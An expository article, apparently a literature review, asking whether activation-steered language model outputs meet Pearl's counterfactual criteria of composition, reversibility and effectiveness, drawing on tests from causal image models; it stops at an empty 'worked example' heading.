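# Do steered language model outputs count as valid counterfactuals? Testing activation steering for composition, reversibility and effectiveness

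## What activation steering does and what a counterfactual is

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers the model computes while it runs. It leaves the weights learned in training unchanged. Researchers use it to control models, for instance to make them refuse harmful requests more often. They also use it to study models by changing one internal quantity and comparing the new text with the old. They often interpret the new text as what the model would have written if that quantity had been different.

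A claim of that form is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed most of the mathematical theory of counterfactuals. People who build causal models of images, mostly for medical use, have taken three criteria from this theory: composition (an edit that should change nothing changes nothing), reversibility (undoing an edit restores the original) and effectiveness (an edit has its intended effect). No published study seems to have run all three tests on a language model, so most of the evidence about steering comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

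### How a transformer passes activations along

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and nearly all current ones are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector as a running sum. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back, so the vector at any depth equals the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. This sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. An activation has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

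Inside a layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens by computing something from the activation at one token and adding the result to the activation at another. A second component then processes each token's activation separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. The model appends that token to the text and repeats the process to produce the next one.

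Layers communicate by adding to the residual stream, and anyone who can modify the running program can add to it too. Later layers process the addition just as they process the output of an earlier layer. It stays in the sum unless something downstream cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do remove what others have added. Attention can carry the addition's effects to later tokens, so one small edit can affect much of the text that follows.

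### Adding, clamping and projecting

The commonest edit replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is the number that multiplies it. The vector usually comes from contrasting examples. The experimenter runs the model on two sets of texts, say harmful requests and harmless ones, records the activation at a chosen layer for each text, and subtracts one average from the other:

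v = (mean activation on set A) − (mean activation on set B)

According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), Turner and colleagues took the differences in activations between opposing prompts in 2023, and Rimsky and colleagues averaged them over many examples in 2024 to get a steadier direction.

The recipe leaves many choices open. *Steering Awareness* (2025) took the activation on the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the mean activation over 152 neutral words. It left the vector at its natural length and added it about two thirds of the way through the model, at the last token of the prompt only. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) scaled the vector to length one and added it at layer 40, at every token. A steering strength of 4 is therefore a quite different intervention in the two set-ups. The choice of examples also matters. *Where Steering Signals Come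 From* (2026) varied only the activations used to build the vector, across three models and four families of tasks, and found that this substantially changed how well steering worked. The best vectors came from moments when the model was about to produce the behaviour, rather than from text in which the behaviour merely appeared.

The usual justification for activation steering is the observation that models represent many human concepts as directions in activation space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites this observation for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same hypothesis but still describes it as "unclear precisely why activation steering methods work". A steering vector computed as a difference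 of averages also picks up every other difference between the two sets of examples. If the polite examples happen to be longer than the rude ones, the politeness vector will partly represent length.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers another source of directions. It is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, computes a reading for each dictionary entry i:

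fᵢ(h) = max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers, and the maximum sets every negative result to zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the readings, with a learned direction dᵢ for each entry and a constant vector b:

ĥ = b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …

Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty that pushes most of the readings to zero. A feature is a dictionary direction together with its reading. Unlike a contrastive vector, a feature has no label at first, so people or other models have to identify what it responds to after training.

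In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such networks on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the originals, so up to 35% was lost.

To steer with a feature, the researchers clamp it: they set its reading to a value of their choosing during the run. When they clamped a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times the highest value they had observed, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. An experimenter who clamps has to decide what to do with the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Passing on ĥ discards it. Keeping it and changing only feature i to the value c amounts to

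h → h + (c − fᵢ(h))dᵢ

which is again an addition, but one whose size depends on the activation it meets.

Finally, projection deletes a direction. It replaces h with h − (h·u)u, where u is a unit vector in that direction, leaving no component along u. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes the same operation for whole subspaces, as a way to remove a concept such as gender from a model's representations.

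An example with two-number activations shows how the edits differ. Let u be the direction (1, 0), and let a feature's reading be the first number.

| Edit | Result from (3, 4) | Result from (9, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2u | (5, 4) | (11, 4) |
| Clamp the reading to 10 | (10, 4) | (10, 4) |
| Project out u | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, so they stay as far apart as before. Clamping and projection set them all to the same value. The difference matters because a counterfactual normally specifies a value ("had the tone been formal") rather than an amount of change.

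### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what occurs together in observed data. Intervention concerns what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a case already observed if something had been different. What sounds like the same question can have a different answer at each level, and a structural causal model can be used to compute all three. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) defines such a model as a set of functions, each of which determines one variable from the others and from background conditions that the model does not explain.

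Take a market garden with many plots. For each plot, S is the quality of the soil, X the litres of water a day and Y the harvest in kilograms. The gardener gives poor soil more water. Suppose that

S = U₁

X = 6 − S

Y = X + 3S + U₂

U₁ and U₂ are independent noise terms. U₁ stands for whatever determined the soil's condition, and U₂ for pests, seed and everything else that affects the harvest. Over the whole garden, U₁ averages 2 and U₂ averages 0.

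In the records, the plots that get 5 litres a day all have soil of quality 1, since X = 6 − S, and they yield 5 + 3 = 8 kilograms on average, which is the association. If the gardener instead gives every plot 5 litres regardless of its soil, X = 5 replaces the second equation. Soil quality averages 2 across the garden, so the average harvest is 5 + 6 = 11 kilograms. This is the effect of the intervention, and it is higher than 8 because only plots with poor soil get 5 litres in the records.

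One plot got 3 litres last summer and yielded 14 kilograms. Pearl's procedure for working out what it would have yielded on 5 litres has three steps.

1. Abduction infers the noise from what happened. Three litres means that the soil has quality 3, so U₁ = 3. The harvest equation then reads 14 = 3 + 9 + U₂, so U₂ = 2: this plot did better than its soil and water explain.
2. Action replaces the equation for water with X = 5 and leaves the others alone.
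3. Prediction solves the altered model with the inferred noise: Y = 5 + 9 + 2 = 16.

The answer for this plot is 16 kilograms, compared with an average of 11 for the garden. Without abduction, the same procedure would use average noise and return 11. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) states the general rule that the procedure answers only interventional questions when the abduction step is empty. Work on causal image models would call water an attribute of the harvest, meaning a direct cause that one may wish to change (causal papers call it a parent). The noise is everything else that shaped the observation, and a counterfactual has to keep it unchanged.

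The gardener could find the 11 by experiment, but not the 16, because last summer happened only once. Similarly, Pearl notes that no trial can measure what fraction of the patients who recovered with a drug would not have recovered without it, since nobody can go through the same illness both with and without the drug.

More data of the same kind would not help either. Suppose that half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill without it and keep everyone else ill. Trials would show the same recovery rates under both hypotheses, but the hypotheses imply opposite outcomes for each patient had their treatment been different. Ravfogel and colleagues stress the same point for language models, where two causal models can agree on the results of all interventions and still disagree on the counterfactuals.

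### Where steering stands

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the three levels to language models, using refusal as their example. At the level of association, an activation predicts whether the model will refuse. At the level of intervention, changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual question would be what change to the activation would have made the model refuse a single prompt that got past its safeguards.

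They place steering on the second level. If the output varies with α, the vector gives some control over behaviour, but this does not show that the model contains a variable for refusal and that v is that variable. The vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and steering may exploit a shortcut that the model's normal computation does not use. Papers often blur this distinction. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how literally one takes verbs such as "encodes", and they present it as a sign of unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

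Unlike a patient or a garden plot, a language model can be rerun on the same prompt. The steering runs in *From Behavior to Mechanism* always took the most probable next token, so any difference between the outputs was due to α alone. With random sampling, the experimenter would also have to hold the random draws fixed. A pair of runs like this shows what the model would have written on this prompt if someone had added αv at layer 40. But people usually want to answer a different counterfactual question, such as what the model would have written if it had been less honest or had not noticed an error. The garden example assumed the equations needed to answer such questions, but nobody has them for a language model.

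Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short program in which a function multiplies 1 by 2, and asked for its output. Normally the model went through the code in three numbered steps and answered 2. When they clamped a feature for addition at five times its maximum, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its arguments. The steered reply also put the answer first and dropped the numbered steps. Claude might have made the same changes if it had mistaken the function for one that adds without being steered, but they could also be a side effect of the clamping that has nothing to do with addition. We can't tell which from the two replies alone. Steering is an intervention by construction, but more must hold before a steered output can be read as the counterfactual of one particular output.

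## The three criteria and how image models are tested with them

An image model can redraw a patient's brain scan as it would have looked if the patient had been ten years older, but there is no real image to compare it with. Researchers can instead check whether the model's edits obey rules that all counterfactuals obey. *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) turned three such rules into measurements, which later work on medical images has adopted.

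### Rules that hold in every causal model

The rules go back to two mathematical results from 1998. David Galles and Judea Pearl proved that composition, effectiveness and reversibility hold in all structural causal models. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern proved that they are complete, which means roughly that any other rule that holds for counterfactuals in all such models follows from them. For the variables of a causal model, the rules are:

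- Composition: setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway affects no other variable.
- Effectiveness: setting a variable to a value makes it take that value.
- Reversibility: if setting A to a makes B equal b, and setting B to b makes A equal a, then A equals a and B equals b without any intervention.

The garden plot from the previous section got 3 litres of water on soil of quality 3 and yielded 14 kilograms. Setting its water to 3 litres gives 3 + 9 + 2 = 14 again, as composition requires. Effectiveness is guaranteed here, because the intervention replaces the equation for water with the chosen value. It is worth testing only when a learned program makes the edit, since the program may fail to carry it out.

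Reversibility rules out models in which feedback between variables allows several solutions. Suppose two shops always match each other's price. Setting either shop's price to 10 makes the other's 10, but the same holds for 11 or 12, so the equations don't determine the actual price.

In a model without feedback, which causal papers call acyclic, reversibility follows from composition. In the garden, water affects the harvest but not the other way round. Suppose the water is 3 litres when someone sets the harvest to 14, and the harvest is 14 when someone sets the water to 3 litres. Setting the harvest cannot change the water, so the water was already 3 litres. By composition, setting it to 3 litres changes nothing, so the actual harvest is 14.

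### The counterfactual function

An image model treats the image x as the product of its attributes, pa, and the noise ε:

x = g(ε, pa)

With pa* for the new attributes, Pearl's three steps end in the counterfactual image g(ε, pa*). Monteiro and colleagues fold them into one counterfactual function,

x* = f(x, pa, pa*)

which takes an image, its attributes and the new attributes, and returns the counterfactual image. The noise no longer appears in it, so one can test any program that takes these inputs without knowing how it works inside. For the garden, with water X and soil S as the attributes of a harvest y, the function is

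f(y, (X, S), (X*, S*)) = y + (X* − X) + 3(S* − S)

For the plot above, with the water changed to 5 litres and the soil left alone, this gives 14 + 2 = 16 kilograms, the same answer as the three steps.

In terms of f, the rules become three equations:

composition: f(x, pa, pa) = x

reversibility: f(f(x, pa, pa*), pa*, pa) = x

effectiveness: Pa(f(x, pa, pa*)) = pa*

Pa is an oracle that returns an image's true attributes. The reversibility equation requires that going from the original to the counterfactual and back returns the original, which is stronger than requiring no feedback. Monteiro and colleagues derive it by treating an observation and its counterfactual as the two variables in the original rule. Their derivation also assumes that the function g is invertible, so that for given attributes each image can come from only one value of the noise. Inverting g then gives the same ε for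 x and x*, and g(ε, pa) returns x.

This assumption fails for photographs of rooms if the attribute is whether the light is on. In complete darkness every room gives the same black picture, so the correct counterfactual for "had the light been off" is black. But nobody can recover the furniture from a black picture, so switching the light back on will produce some other room. A correct counterfactual function can therefore fail the reversibility test. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that in most real cases it is hard to tell whether the true process is invertible, and they assume that it is for their experiments. Composition does not need this assumption, because any noise value that fits the image and its attributes will, by definition, reproduce the image when the attributes stay the same.

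### From rules to measurements

A learned function, written f̂, will satisfy none of the equations exactly, so Monteiro and colleagues measure how far it misses:

composition = d(x, f̂ᵐ(x, pa, pa))

reversibility = d(x, p̂ᵐ(x, pa, pa*)), where p̂(x, pa, pa*) = f̂(f̂(x, pa, pa*), pa*, pa)

effectiveness for attribute k = dₖ(P̂aₖ(f̂ₖ(x, paₖ, paₖ*)), paₖ*)

In the first two formulas, d is the average difference in intensity between corresponding pixels, so 0 is a perfect score. The superscript m is the number of times the experimenter applies the edit, feeding each result back in. A null edit, which sets the attributes to the values they already have, may do damage that is too slight to notice after one round but obvious after ten. Some distances match human perception better, but they come from trained networks, and Monteiro and colleagues wanted a measure that does not depend on training data.

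Measuring effectiveness unavoidably involves that dependence. Nobody has the true oracle Pa, so P̂aₖ is a pseudo-oracle, which is a classifier or hand-written program that estimates attribute k from the image. The distance dₖ is accuracy for categories, such as which digit an image shows, and absolute error for quantities, such as a shade of colour.

The function f̂ₖ changes attribute k and holds the others fixed. In an ordinary intervention in a causal model, changing a patient's age would also change whatever age causes. Editing one attribute at a time lets the experimenter see which edits work and what else they change. The order of these edits should not affect the result.

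### Coloured digits

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Monteiro and colleagues coloured each digit, so every image had two attributes, digit and hue. Stroke thickness, slant and the other features of the handwriting were part of the noise.

Most of the models were variational autoencoders. An encoder compresses the image and its attributes into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds an image from the code and whichever attributes it receives. The code serves as the noise. To turn a 3 into an 8, the model encodes the image with the label 3 and decodes the result with the label 8. Another model was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network edits images while another learns to tell the edited images from real ones. Its training included an added penalty for changing an image under a null edit.

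For comparison they included two functions that cannot infer the noise at all. The identity function returns its input untouched. The other was an autoencoder with its encoder removed, which receives a random code and so draws a new digit in somebody else's handwriting, with the requested attributes. These are the results when digit and hue were independent in the training data:

| Function | Composition distance | Correct digit after a digit edit | Reversibility distance after a digit edit |
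|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.00 | 10.50% | 0.00 |
| Autoencoder without encoder | 19.04 | 97.08% | 19.04 |
| Autoencoder | 5.98 | 98.68% | 7.67 |
| GAN | 4.92 | 94.28% | 9.22 |

The identity function, which returns the image unchanged, scores perfectly on composition and reversibility. It fails only on effectiveness, where its 10.5% is about what chance would give, since a new digit drawn at random will sometimes equal the old one. Good scores for composition and reversibility therefore mean little without evidence that the edit works. The model without an encoder would beat the GAN on effectiveness alone, because its images show the right digit 97% of the time, but those images are unrelated to the one being edited.

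Neither of the two serious models is better on all three criteria. The GAN preserves images better under a null edit, while the autoencoder changes digits more reliably and returns closer to the original when the edit is reversed.

The autoencoder's composition distance rose from 5.98 after one null edit to 17.36 after ten, close to the 19.04 of the model that draws a new digit every time. Each edit lost a little of the handwriting until almost none was left. Monteiro and colleagues did not find this drift in a second experiment, on computer-drawn pictures of simple 3D objects, where the autoencoder's distance was 1.62 after both one null edit and ten. Six attributes, such as the object's shape and the colour of the wall, determine those pictures completely, so there is no noise to lose and the model can redraw them from the attributes.

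### Training data in which attributes go together

In real data, attributes are often correlated. To imitate this, Monteiro and colleagues made a set of images in which each digit appeared only in its own narrow range of hues. They trained the same models on this set and tested them on images where digit and hue were independent.

The autoencoder still produced the correct digit in 97.12% of digit edits, but the error in hue, which a digit edit should leave alone, rose from 1.29 to 10.74 percentage points of the colour range. The model had learned that the digit and its colour go together, so changing one also changed the other. The digit score barely changed, so measuring it alone would have missed the fault. The composition distance also rose, from 5.98 to 9.20.

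One remedy is to resample the training data so that the attributes become independent. This works only if every combination of attributes sometimes occurs in the data. When some combinations were missing, resampling reduced the hue error only to 6.38. When 1% of the training images had a random hue, resampling reduced the error from 8.52 to 2.31, though the 8.52 varied a lot between training runs.

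Correlated data can corrupt the pseudo-oracle too, because a classifier may learn to recognise a digit partly by its colour. When the classifiers were trained on the data that lacked some combinations, the same autoencoder scored 53.77% on digit accuracy instead of 97.12%. The models' ranks shifted by less than one place on average, so a poor pseudo-oracle can still be useful for comparing models even when an individual score is off by more than 40 points.

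### Faces

The third experiment used photographs of celebrities and two attributes, smiling and wearing glasses. The model was a deep autoencoder with 42 layers of codes, from coarse to fine. An experimenter can keep all the codes inferred from the photograph, or keep only the coarse ones and draw the rest at random. Monteiro and colleagues varied how many they kept and measured effectiveness with the F1 score of a smile classifier. The F1 score combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

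| Layers kept | Composition distance | Reversibility distance | F1 for smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.10 | 59.52 | 0.984 |
| 8 | 20.89 | 22.60 | 0.933 |
| 24 | 6.61 | 9.88 | 0.886 |
| 42 | 3.66 | 5.70 | 0.848 |

Models that keep more of the original change the expression less reliably. Codes inferred from a smiling face contain traces of the smile, and a decoder that receives all of them can rebuild the face largely without using the attribute it was given. The same trade-off appeared in a related set of models that kept all 42 layers and were trained with a penalty that limited how much information the codes carried about the image. Raising the penalty from its lowest to its highest setting increased the composition distance from 1.79 to 12.21 and F1 from 0.536 to 0.952.

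The classifier reached an F1 of about 0.934 on real photographs and 0.984 on the edited faces in the first row of the table, so it detected smiles more easily in the edited faces than in real ones. The comparison is rough, because F1 also depends on how many faces in the set are smiling, but it suggests that a very high effectiveness score can come from exaggerated smiles.

### Brain scans and chest X-rays

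De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) applied the tests to medical images in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*. They trained deep autoencoders on brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and on chest X-rays from a public American collection. Their edits followed an assumed causal graph, unlike the one-attribute edits above. For example, the graph treated age as a cause of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), so changing the age could also change the diagnosis.

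At first, the new attributes had too little effect on their models' output, as with the face model. To correct this, they trained predictors to estimate each attribute from an image, then trained the image model further so that the predictors' estimates for its output would match the requested values. They measured effectiveness by ROC AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The further training raised the AUC from 0.724 to 0.982 for edits of the diagnosis in X-rays, and from 0.584 to 0.867 for edits of recorded race. The average error after edits of age fell from 10.1 to 6.6 years. In the brain scans, the error for the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities of the brain, fell from 3.9 to 1.8 millilitres.

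These gains are hard to interpret because the predictors that supplied the training signal also served as the pseudo-oracles. A model trained on a predictor's output will score well with that predictor, whether or not a radiologist would see the change. The race predictor reached only 0.750 on real X-rays, compared with 0.867 on edited ones. Errors in the patients' records could explain part of this gap, since real X-rays are scored against those records and edited ones against the requested value, which is known with certainty.

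They cannot easily explain what happened to race when the edit concerned only sex. Before the extra training, the predictor for race scored 0.745 on these edited images, about the same as on real X-rays. Afterwards it scored 0.839, so the images now showed race more clearly than real ones do. An edit should leave other attributes as readable as before, so a higher score is a sign of unwanted change. Unwanted change can also lower a score. After edits of race, the predictor for effusion scored 0.874, compared with 0.942 on real X-rays.

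De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues showed composition on the scans and X-rays with pictures of null edits, in which the patients remain recognisable. They did not report round trips for these images. The strongest numerical evidence on medical images therefore concerns effectiveness, the criterion that depends most on the quality of the judge.

### Why stronger guidance has a cost

More recent work uses diffusion models, which turn random static into an image by removing a little static at each of many steps. At each step, a network estimates how much of the current picture is static. A deterministic version of this process can also run backwards, from a finished image to the static it would have come from, and that static serves as the noise. To make a counterfactual, one runs the image backwards with its old attributes and then forwards with the new ones. If the attributes stay the same and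 the network's estimates are perfect, the forward run exactly undoes the backward run, so composition holds.

In practice, the attributes often have too little influence on the result. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier diffusion method on digits and found the requested digit in only 17% of the edited images. The method also had the smallest reversibility distance in the comparison, because it hardly changed the images.

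The usual remedy is guidance. At each step the network makes two estimates, one with the attributes, e(pa*), and one without them, e(∅). The guided estimate exaggerates the difference between them:

e = e(∅) + ω(e(pa*) − e(∅))

A weight ω of 1 gives back the ordinary estimate. With a larger weight, the process favours images in which the attributes are easier to recognise, which raises effectiveness. But the backward run uses the ordinary estimate and the forward run the guided one. Under a null edit, the two estimates for the same picture differ by

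(ω − 1)(e(pa) − e(∅))

which is zero only if ω is 1 or the attributes make no difference. If the estimates are 1.0 without the attributes and 1.5 with them, the backward step uses 1.5, whereas a forward step with ω = 3 uses 2.5. The runs no longer cancel, however good the network is.

Rasal and colleagues measured the result on faces, for edits that add or remove glasses. (The distances use a different pixel scale from the earlier face experiment.)

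| Guidance | F1 for glasses | Composition distance | Reversibility distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.941 | 0.034 | 0.084 |
| ω = 2 | 0.991 | 0.130 | 0.211 |
| ω = 3 | 0.993 | 0.196 | 0.297 |

Raising the weight ω from 2 to 3 improved F1 by only 0.002, while the composition distance grew by half. They argue that the weight is often set too high for counterfactuals because people choose it to get good new images, which have no original to preserve. They also gave the model a second code, which describes the face as a whole and stays fixed during generation. At ω = 2, this made the edited faces resemble the originals more closely by a perceptual measure, but the composition distance was still 0.130.

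For mammograms they used a weight of only 1.2. The task was to remove the small triangular and circular markers that staff stick on the skin before a scan. Classifiers had wrongly learned to associate these markers with cancer. The edits removed about 95% of the triangles and 92% of the circles.

Guidance also makes it unclear what a null edit is. Running it with ω = 1 tests a procedure that nobody uses for actual edits. At the weight used for actual edits, a request to keep the glasses becomes a request to make them more obvious, so the method is meant to change the image. The composition distance for a guided model therefore includes both network errors and an intended effect of guidance, and separating them requires comparing several weights.

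The exaggeration also affects attributes that should stay the same, because the new attributes pa* include their old values and a single weight strengthens everything in pa*. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) call this attribute amplification in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*. When they used strong guidance to make a face smile, the person also looked older and acquired glasses. Their method uses one weight for the attributes that should change and another for those that should stay fixed.

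They compared the methods on chest X-rays by measuring the change in ROC AUC, in hundredths, for attributes that the edit should have left alone. When the edit changed sex, ordinary guidance raised the AUC for these attributes by 10.7, and the autoencoder of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues raised it by 9.0. Guidance with separate weights raised it by 0.6, while still raising the AUC for sex by 7.6. It also brought round-trip edits of faces closer to the original images. The method requires the user to know in advance which attributes the edit should affect, so it depends on the assumed causal graph.

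### What passing the tests leaves open

The tests have no pass mark. Every learned model described here had a composition distance above zero, so strictly, none of them satisfied composition. The distances are useful for comparing models and identifying what kind of damage an edit does, but interpreting them requires reference points such as the identity function and the model without an encoder. How large a distance is acceptable depends on what the images are for.

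Even perfect scores on all three criteria would not show that the counterfactuals are true. Suppose that slant is part of the noise in handwritten digits, that digits of every colour lean left as often as right, and that a function turns red digits blue and mirrors their slant. A null edit changes nothing, and turning the digits red again mirrors the slant back, which restores the originals. Classifiers detect the requested colour and the same digit. The blue digits are also realistic as a population, because as many lean left as right. But each counterfactual is wrong, because the blue version of a digit should have kept its slant.

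This function is the correct counterfactual function of a different causal model, in which the colour determines whether a given writer's digits lean left or right. Both models produce exactly the same data and give the same results for all interventions, like the two hypotheses about the drug in the previous section. Completeness does not help to choose between them, because it guarantees only that answers which obey the rules fit some causal model, and there may be many. Monteiro and colleagues therefore claim only to measure soundness, and say that data alone cannot identify the true model. Someone who suspected the mirrored slant could add slant to the list of attributes and measure it, but the same problem would remain for everything still in the noise.

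The tests do not check the causal graph either. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues stress that any conclusion from their method depends on the graph they assumed. If the graph wrongly includes an effect of age on pleural effusion, their model may add fluid around the lungs when it makes a patient older. The pseudo-oracle would detect that fluid, and the edit would score as a success.

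## Writing steering as a counterfactual function

The tests of Monteiro and colleagues apply to any program that computes a counterfactual function f(x, pa, pa*), so they could in principle apply to a steered language model. But a steering run takes a prompt, a vector and a strength as inputs, and none of these is an observation x or a new attribute value pa*.

### Matching the parts

The obvious choice for the observation is the text the model wrote. The attribute is then the property of the text that the vector should control, such as its tone or whether it is a refusal. The noise is everything else that shaped the text: the prompt, the weights and the random draws that picked each token.

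Abduction is easier for language models than for image models. An image model has to infer the noise from a finished picture, whereas rerunning a language model on the same prompt keeps everything fixed except the random draws. This advantage applies only to text that the model itself generated from a known prompt. A letter written by a person has no run to repeat, whereas an image model can edit a photograph from any camera.

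What counts as noise is partly a modelling choice. Ravfogel and colleagues treat the tokens, the activations and even the weights as variables they can intervene on, so the only noise left is the random draws, which they model as Gumbel noise. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) offers a rival account, in which counterfactual distributions take the same form as observed ones.

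The attribute is harder to match. Joshi and colleagues pose a counterfactual question about refusal in which the activation is what changes. People who steer for tone want to change the tone, and they edit the activation only to do that. Their claim therefore has two parts, each of which can fail separately: that the edit gives the activation the intended value, and that an activation with this value gives the text the intended tone.

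### Three levels at which to test

An experimenter can therefore take the observation at three levels.

| | Edited activation | Next-token probabilities | Finished text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Activation at one layer and token | Probability of every token in the vocabulary | The text |
| Attribute | Feature's reading, or position along a direction | Probability of chosen words | Tone, refusal, a diagnosis |
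| Held fixed | The rest of the activation | Prompt, weights, text so far | Prompt, weights, random draws |
| Pseudo-oracle | SAE encoder or linear classifier | A sum over the chosen words | Classifier, keyword search or judge |

A test on the edited activation checks only the arithmetic of the edit and the quality of the encoder, because it doesn't run the rest of the model. A test on the next token can use exact probabilities from a single pass through the model, so random sampling doesn't affect the result. Finished texts are what people usually care about, but they are the hardest to compare. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one early difference can make two texts diverge. After that, the two runs are processing different texts, and the steered activations no longer have original counterparts.

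An effect at one level may not appear at the next. Suppose steering raises the probability of "sorry" from 2% to 30% while another word stays at 50%. A model that always picks the most probable token will still write the other word.

The right output also does not show that the activation took the intended value. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained language models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had written the current bit, they edited the activation to represent the opposite bit and left the written token alone. The model then usually computed the next state from the edited bit. The next bit was the one expected from the edit in 80% of cases in one version of the task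 and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same kind in unrelated directions. When they kept the edited bit and changed the upcoming move, the next state changed to match, so the edit had not simply pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

They then applied an ordinary steering vector to the first version of the task. It produced the target answer on 64% of new examples, not far below the 80% from editing the bit directly. Someone who looked only at the answers would have thought the two edits were the same intervention, but only about 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that stored the bit. Shih and colleagues do not rule out that later layers converted the vector into a changed bit.

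### Adding an amount and setting a value

The gardener from the first section could intervene on the water in two ways. Giving every plot 5 litres replaces the equation X = 6 − S with X = 5. Giving every plot 2 litres more than usual replaces it with X = 6 − S + 2, so a plot that got 3 litres now gets 5 and a plot that got 5 gets 7. Ravfogel and colleagues count both as interventions because each replaces the old equation with a new one, but only the first sets the water to a specified value.

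Clamping a feature sets it to a fixed value regardless of its current activation, like giving every plot 5 litres. It also closely follows Pearl's three steps. Let a be the feature's current activation, d its decoder direction and a* the requested value.

1. Abduction removes the feature's contribution and keeps the remainder, r = h − a·d.
2. Action replaces a with a*.
3. Prediction puts the parts back together as r + a*·d.

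The result is the clamping formula from the first section, now in the form of a counterfactual function:

f(h, a, a*) = h + (a* − a)d

It has the same form as the garden's function, where the harvest changed by the difference between the new and old amounts of water. Templeton and colleagues clamp this way and leave the SAE's reconstruction error in the remainder.

Adding αv corresponds to giving every plot 2 litres more. This operation includes no target value a* to compare the result with, so effectiveness is undefined. One can only check whether the attribute moved in the right direction. To set the attribute to a target value, the experimenter has to work out how far a given strength moves it.

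*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steers along a direction between two languages and measures strength in units of the average distance between them along it. If English texts average 1 on this axis and French texts average 5, a strength of 1 adds 4 to every activation and moves the average English one to 5. But an English activation that starts at 2 ends at 6, and one that starts at 0 ends at 4. The edit meets the target on average but misses it in most individual cases, and a counterfactual is about an individual case. The tested strengths go up to 30, which in this example would move an activation from 1 to 121.

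The experimenter could instead measure each activation's position along the axis and move it the remaining distance to the target. For an activation h, a direction d of length one and a target t, this gives h + (t − h·d)d, whose position along d is exactly t. This edit is perfectly effective on the activation by construction, but it would be just as effective along a random direction, so the effectiveness score does not measure whether the model uses the axis to choose its language.

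Researchers can also calibrate strength by its effect on behaviour. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest strength at which a feature raised the share of refused prompts by 10 percentage points. They tested 100 features related to refusal in a small Gemma 2 model, at fixed strengths up to 20. Twelve features never reached the threshold. Of the rest, 23 needed a strength of 2, 39 needed 3, 25 needed 5 and one needed 10. A strength of 3 was therefore enough for 62 of the 100 features.

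Some of this variation came from the arrangement of the SAE's directions. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 8 units of one also moves the activation 4 units along the other. Features with many close neighbours tended to need less strength, and Khan and colleagues suggest that the neighbours help produce refusals. If so, the features that need the least strength may also be the least specific.

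This kind of calibration depends on the pseudo-oracle. Here that was a keyword search that caught only 57.5% of refusals, so the researchers expect the true minimum strengths to be lower. The calibration also describes a whole set of prompts, so we cannot infer from ten more refusals in a hundred what should happen to any one prompt.

A clamped value can also be hard to interpret because its scale comes from the SAE. Templeton and colleagues express it as a multiple of the feature's maximum observed activation. They typically had to go beyond the observed range to get interesting results, and mostly used multiples between −10 and 10. No ordinary text shows what a value of five times the maximum should mean.

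*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, includes a variant that clamps only when the current reading is below the target and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged. This changes the counterfactual slightly, to what would have happened if the feature had been at least as strong as the target. Like ordinary clamping, the variant works only if the current reading is reliable.

### A worked example

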